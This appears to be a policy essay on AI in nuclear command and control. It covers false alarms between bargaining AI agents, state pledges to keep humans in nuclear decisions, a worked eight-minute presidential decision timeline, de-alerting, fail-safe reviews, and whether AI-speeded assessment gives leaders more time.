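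A simulated war would make some false alarms much less harmful, because an agent that misread its opponent would start a simulation instead of an attack. But the theory does not yet cover false alarms well. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) assumes for simplicity that neither side has private information, whereas in a false alarm one side believes something the other knows is false. An agent that thinks an attack is already under way may also see no point in simulating one.

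Some readers of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* doubt that people need to work on this now, and one asks in the comments why powerful AI systems would not work it out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but worries that they or their developers might first make a hasty commitment that rules it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports some initial tests of whether current models are willing to make such commitments, and says very limited staff capacity is holding the work back.

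### Whether a known override invites attack

An opponent who knows that an agent will reconsider has a reason to make it reconsider. An attacker could disguise a real attack as a malfunction, plant evidence of a sensor fault, or deny everything. DiGiovanni's agenda identifies a similar weakness in one of the 2024 renegotiation programs, which offers its fallback deal unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

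In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin formalise this objection. Alice is playing chicken against someone who can predict what she will do. If she is certain to dare, a sensible opponent swerves. Then she realises that some opponents might be crazy and dare whatever she does. She loses 10 if they crash and 1 if she swerves, so she should swerve against a daring opponent if, before play begins, she puts the chance that such an opponent is crazy above one in ten. But a sensible opponent who foresees this will also dare, and she will swerve for him too. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best in advance and immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best in advance, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it.

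An agent that deters attacks can avoid much of this problem by committing irrevocably to retaliate if an attack has happened, without committing to believe a particular sensor. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains that an agent may lose by looking at its opponent's commitments before choosing its own, because the opponent may demand more from anyone who looks. That reason for staying ignorant does not apply to whether a missile is in the air, since finding out gives the opponent no such advantage. An agent that cut off all incoming information to avoid pressure would also miss the news that its alarm was false.

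The earlier payoffs give a rough idea of how much a check would weaken deterrence. An agent whose check wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of real attacks would still answer the other 95 per cent, far more than it needs to deter an attacker who gains 10 and risks losing 100. Even if a skilled attacker could get half of its attacks dismissed, attacking would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than about half the loss from retaliation. The objection is stronger when retaliation is mild or the gain is very large.

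The agent needs evidence that neither the original sensor nor the other agent controls. It could also ask the other agent, but a guilty agent would deny an attack as readily as an innocent one. Records that the other agent cannot forge would be more useful. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what happened, including promises not to use certain actions. If two agents had made such promises, each could look for a specific broken promise before deciding that the other had attacked.

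Waiting for this evidence barely weakens the threat if the agent can still retaliate an hour later, because the attacker faces the same retaliation. If the attack would destroy the agent's ability to respond, waiting does weaken the threat, as it does for missiles in silos.

In the meantime the agent can take reversible steps, such as suspending a contract instead of cancelling it, or cutting off its own network instead of disabling someone else's. Its operators have to be sure that the step is reversible. The officer in Iraq who ordered Patriot launchers made ready did not realise that they would fire. The other agent must also not treat the precaution as an attack. If it is committed to punishing any interruption of supply, a suspended contract could start the exchange that the delay was meant to prevent. The owners of the two agents could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on a list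 of precautions that neither agent will respond to.

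## Keeping a person in the decision, or giving that person more time

A nuclear state can try to avoid firing on a false alarm by requiring that a person always makes the decision. It can also adopt a slower posture, so that nobody has to decide within minutes. A state can do both, but the nuclear powers have mostly promised human control and said much less about giving that person more time.

### Promises of human control

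In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. The same year, the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper to maintain human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, listed the joint paper and later pledges in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to Nobel laureates in July. He also noted that the State Department's 2023 draft declaration on military AI asked other governments to make the same promise, but the current version leaves it out.

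On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, a policy in that year's defence act, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, defends it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authority.

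The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against, although the text cites Britain and France's own promise. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI on the grounds that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

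| Text | What people must control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Washington repeated the promise in a 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No binding agreement has followed |
| US statute, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | US policy, with no enforcement mechanism in the section |
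| UN resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not binding; the subject is on the agenda of the 2026 session |

No nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026). The 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar demand on 4 December 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

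In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both sides wanted a human involved in launching any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes nothing from him about nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

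### What the promises leave open

These texts cover different stages of the process. Biden and Xi's statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a machine could still produce the warning that prompts it. The American statute covers the steps after the president has decided. The 2022 paper also covers the information a leader receives, but an officer reading out an AI system's assessment might count as human involvement.

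Russia's promise is equally flexible. In May 2026 Russia reported that human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". That could be true even if, as a retired Russian general says, Perimeter now has an automatic mode, as long as Russia counts switching it on as the decisive human act.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A person in the loop usually has to act before anything happens, while a person on the loop can only stop a machine that is already acting. The Soviet scheme put a person on the loop, because its command rockets would have flown unless someone cancelled them. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* adds that a formal agreement would have to define autonomy.

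The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the political principle into operational safeguards. Kimball's speech suggests that states could, for example, keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch systems, bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, and report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. His September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), adds independent audits. A physical barrier would stop the software from launching a missile, but a president could still believe its false warning.

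The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants each nuclear-armed state to look for such weaknesses itself. Its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes fail-safe reviews as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a country's nuclear weapon systems, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. A country can carry one out without negotiating with anyone. Congress required an American review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024. According to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents*, in 2023 security experts called on all nuclear-armed states to do the same, and workshops have since taken place with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

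In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that older reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It adds that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up with events.

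A review could find a shared fault like the telephone switch that failed in 1961. But the group's examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks, safety switches and a rule that no one can launch a weapon alone. These mainly prevent unauthorised launches and accidental detonations, and would not stop a president from giving an authorised launch order because of a false alarm. A review that did not question launch on warning would therefore miss much of the danger.

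An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. Such a limit would at least cover the whole system, including the posture, so a country could exceed it even with a person in the loop. But compliance would be hard to prove, because the record of real warnings is far too short to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

### Eight minutes for the president

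A promise of human control can mean little under a short deadline, as the earlier example of 200 missiles launched at noon shows. Suppose satellites detect the missiles at 12.02 and officers take six minutes to judge the warning, about as long as they took in November 1979. If it takes another four minutes to bring the president into the call and three to explain the attack and the options, both assumed figures, the briefing ends at 12.15. On RAND's estimate of how long a launch takes, the president must decide by 12.23, which leaves eight minutes.

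| Event | Time | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 12.02 | 21 |
| Officers finish judging the warning | 12.08 | 15 |
| President joins the call | 12.12 | 11 |
| Briefing ends | 12.15 | 8 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 12.23 | 0 |

The northern radars begin to report at about 12.15, just as the briefing ends, and provide the first independent evidence. If a launch takes only three minutes, as Blair believed, the president has 12 minutes instead of eight. McDonnell Douglas's slower figures leave the president no time. The officers could also take longer, as on 3 June 1980, when NORAD assessed the information as false about 15 minutes after the first false reading. With that delay, the briefing would end at 12.24, a minute after the deadline.

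This timetable is consistent with every promise of human control, because people assess the warning and the president gives the order. But in eight minutes the president can do little to check the officers' assessment. A president might still refuse to launch because a surprise attack would make no political sense. Without a reason like that, the decision could amount to formal approval of what the officers have already concluded.

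If the president instead waits for detonations, the alarm proves false at 12.30, seven minutes after the old deadline. Waiting gives this protection regardless of how well the president or the officers judge the warning. Human control still matters under the slower posture because a machine that fired after the first explosion might start a war over an accidental detonation.

### Ways to slow the decision

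The simplest change is to stop planning to launch on warning. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, urged all nuclear-armed states to rule out using nuclear weapons before confirming a nuclear attack on their soil. This requires new plans and training but no new equipment. The missiles could remain ready to fire, but no one would ask the president to launch them based on a warning alone.

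Taking missiles off alert, or "de-alerting", physically delays a launch. Crews might store the warheads separately from the missiles, or block the silo doors so that opening them takes hours. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, but Clinton and Yeltsin later agreed only to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, which Blair says "added not a single second" to the launch procedures. He wrote in 2014 that hundreds of land-based missiles could still be fired within two minutes, and hundreds more from submarines within twelve.

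Both changes are easier for a country that relies on submarines, because an attacker cannot locate the submarines and destroy their missiles. Kimball argues that the option to launch promptly is unnecessary because enough American and Russian forces would survive even a massive attack to retaliate devastatingly.

Sharing launch data would prevent some false alarms or end them sooner. The 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches did not cover the Norwegian rocket of 1995. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data, but it never opened. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, proposes joint missile notification systems for the United States and China because it considers a law on human control essential but insufficient.

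Shared data would be most useful for research rockets and launches by third countries, where neither side has a reason to lie. It can support a slower posture but cannot replace one, because in a crisis officers might suspect that data from the other side was part of an attack. A Soviet officer in 1983, for example, would have had little reason to believe an American assurance that nobody had fired.

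### Objections and replies

A standard objection to de-alerting is that a crisis would start a race to put missiles back on alert. If one side starts, the other may follow for fear of being caught with its missiles disabled, and whichever finishes first has a reason to strike before the other is ready. The Obama administration rejected lower alert levels in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review partly because an adversary might attack before American missiles were ready again.

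The best reply to the objection about a race to re-alert is that winning would gain a country little, because the loser could still retaliate from submarines at sea. A race lasting a day also leaves far more time for diplomacy than an eight-minute decision. Crises pose a harder problem. Barrett and colleagues estimate that they account for about half the risk of accidental war, and if both sides restore their alert when a crisis starts, de-alerting offers the least protection during the period when it is most needed. Dropping launch on warning avoids this problem, as long as leaders keep to the new plan when they are frightened.

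Defenders of prompt launch also warn that an attack could destroy the silos and the means of ordering retaliation. Blair accepted that command systems were vulnerable, but he did not think launch on warning solved the problem. He cited Ronald Reagan's memoirs, which put the flight time of missiles from Soviet submarines at six minutes. That could be too little time even to notify the president. Mobile command posts and other backups protect against such an attack better than a faster decision does.

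The argument about silos is weaker for the United States than for a country with few submarines at sea, because losing its silos would hurt it less. Russia also has mobile launchers, and Soviet planners once expected that the few that survived an attack could still destroy 80 American targets. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on how much damage it would accept.

Submarines may also become easier to find. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Jack Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them could weaken assured retaliation. An attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If that became possible, the case for waiting would be much weaker, and countries would need other forces that could survive an attack.

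The last common objection is that nobody can verify a promise to wait. Inspectors could check whether warheads are in storage, but a launch plan is easy to hide or change. Promises to keep a human in control have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) argues that agreements limiting AI would be hard to verify, and that analysts should judge the risks of AI as part of the wider nuclear posture.

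A country that really plans to wait rather than launch on warning is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if no other country believes it will. An opponent who doubts the promise must still allow for a prompt launch, which preserves some of the deterrence that defenders of launch-on-warning want. But that opponent has less reason to slow its own forces in return, and if it doesn't, its false alarms will remain just as dangerous.

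### What happens to the minutes AI saves

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster. If AI cut the assessment in the timetable above from six minutes to one, the briefing would end at 12.10 and the president would have 13 minutes instead of eight.

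But the northern radars would still not report until about 12.15, because software cannot change when a missile rises above their horizon. The president would benefit only by waiting for their reports. A faster process might encourage officers to ask for a decision as soon as the briefing ended. If they did, the president would be deciding on satellite data alone.

Faster assessment could also extend launch on warning to attacks that used to be too quick for it. Suppose a submarine-launched missile has a flight time of 15 minutes and a launch takes three, so the president must decide by minute 12. Under the old timetable the briefing ends at minute 15, so planners have to rely on retaliating later. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the briefing ends at minute 10 and the president has two minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, which is a more dangerous option than retaliating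 later. SIPRI likewise warns that integrating AI could push states towards launch on warning.

Armed forces appear to want the speed of AI for themselves, rather than to give a person more time to decide. According to Kimball, the commander of US nuclear forces said in 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage", and his successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that military AI is shortening the interval between alert and action in all nine nuclear-armed states. These statements are too general to show whether a president would have more or less time. A force could use AI to speed up routine analysis without changing the deadline for a launch.

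The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends using AI in early warning to create more time for the decision. A government could make that binding with a rule barring officers from asking for a decision until a second kind of sensor has reported, even if the assessment is ready sooner. If a missile were fired from close by, the rule might leave no time for a prompt launch, and the government would have to accept waiting.

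### Evidence that would favour each remedy

Experiments could show how much human control helps under a short deadline. Researchers might give experienced officers and former officials a mix of realistic true and false warnings, with either eight minutes or half an hour to judge them. Some would see only an AI system's assessment, while others would also see the sensor data. If people with eight minutes and the sensor data rarely accepted false warnings or dismissed true ones, better information might be enough to give them real control. If they did well only with half an hour, that would favour a slower posture.

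No experiment of this kind could settle the whole question, because waiting for detonations protects against false alarms even when people judge badly. Strong evidence against waiting would have to come from elsewhere, such as trials showing that an enemy could track most submarines at once, or exercises in which surviving commanders regularly failed to send a retaliation order. Shanahan's article cautions that exercises and wargames cannot capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so even good results would leave some doubt.

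Governments could test whether faster AI assessment gives a president more time to decide. They already run missile-warning exercises, and could compare how long the person playing the president has to decide before and after AI is introduced. If assessment gets faster but that person gets no more time, a promise to keep a human in the loop is a poor substitute for a later deadline for the decision.

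On present evidence, the United States has the strongest case for waiting, because its submarines can retaliate even if its silos are destroyed. The case is less certain for a country whose submarines or communications might not survive. For a state considering automatic launch, a firm requirement of human control is more urgent than a later deadline, because extra time offers no protection if a machine can launch without human approval.
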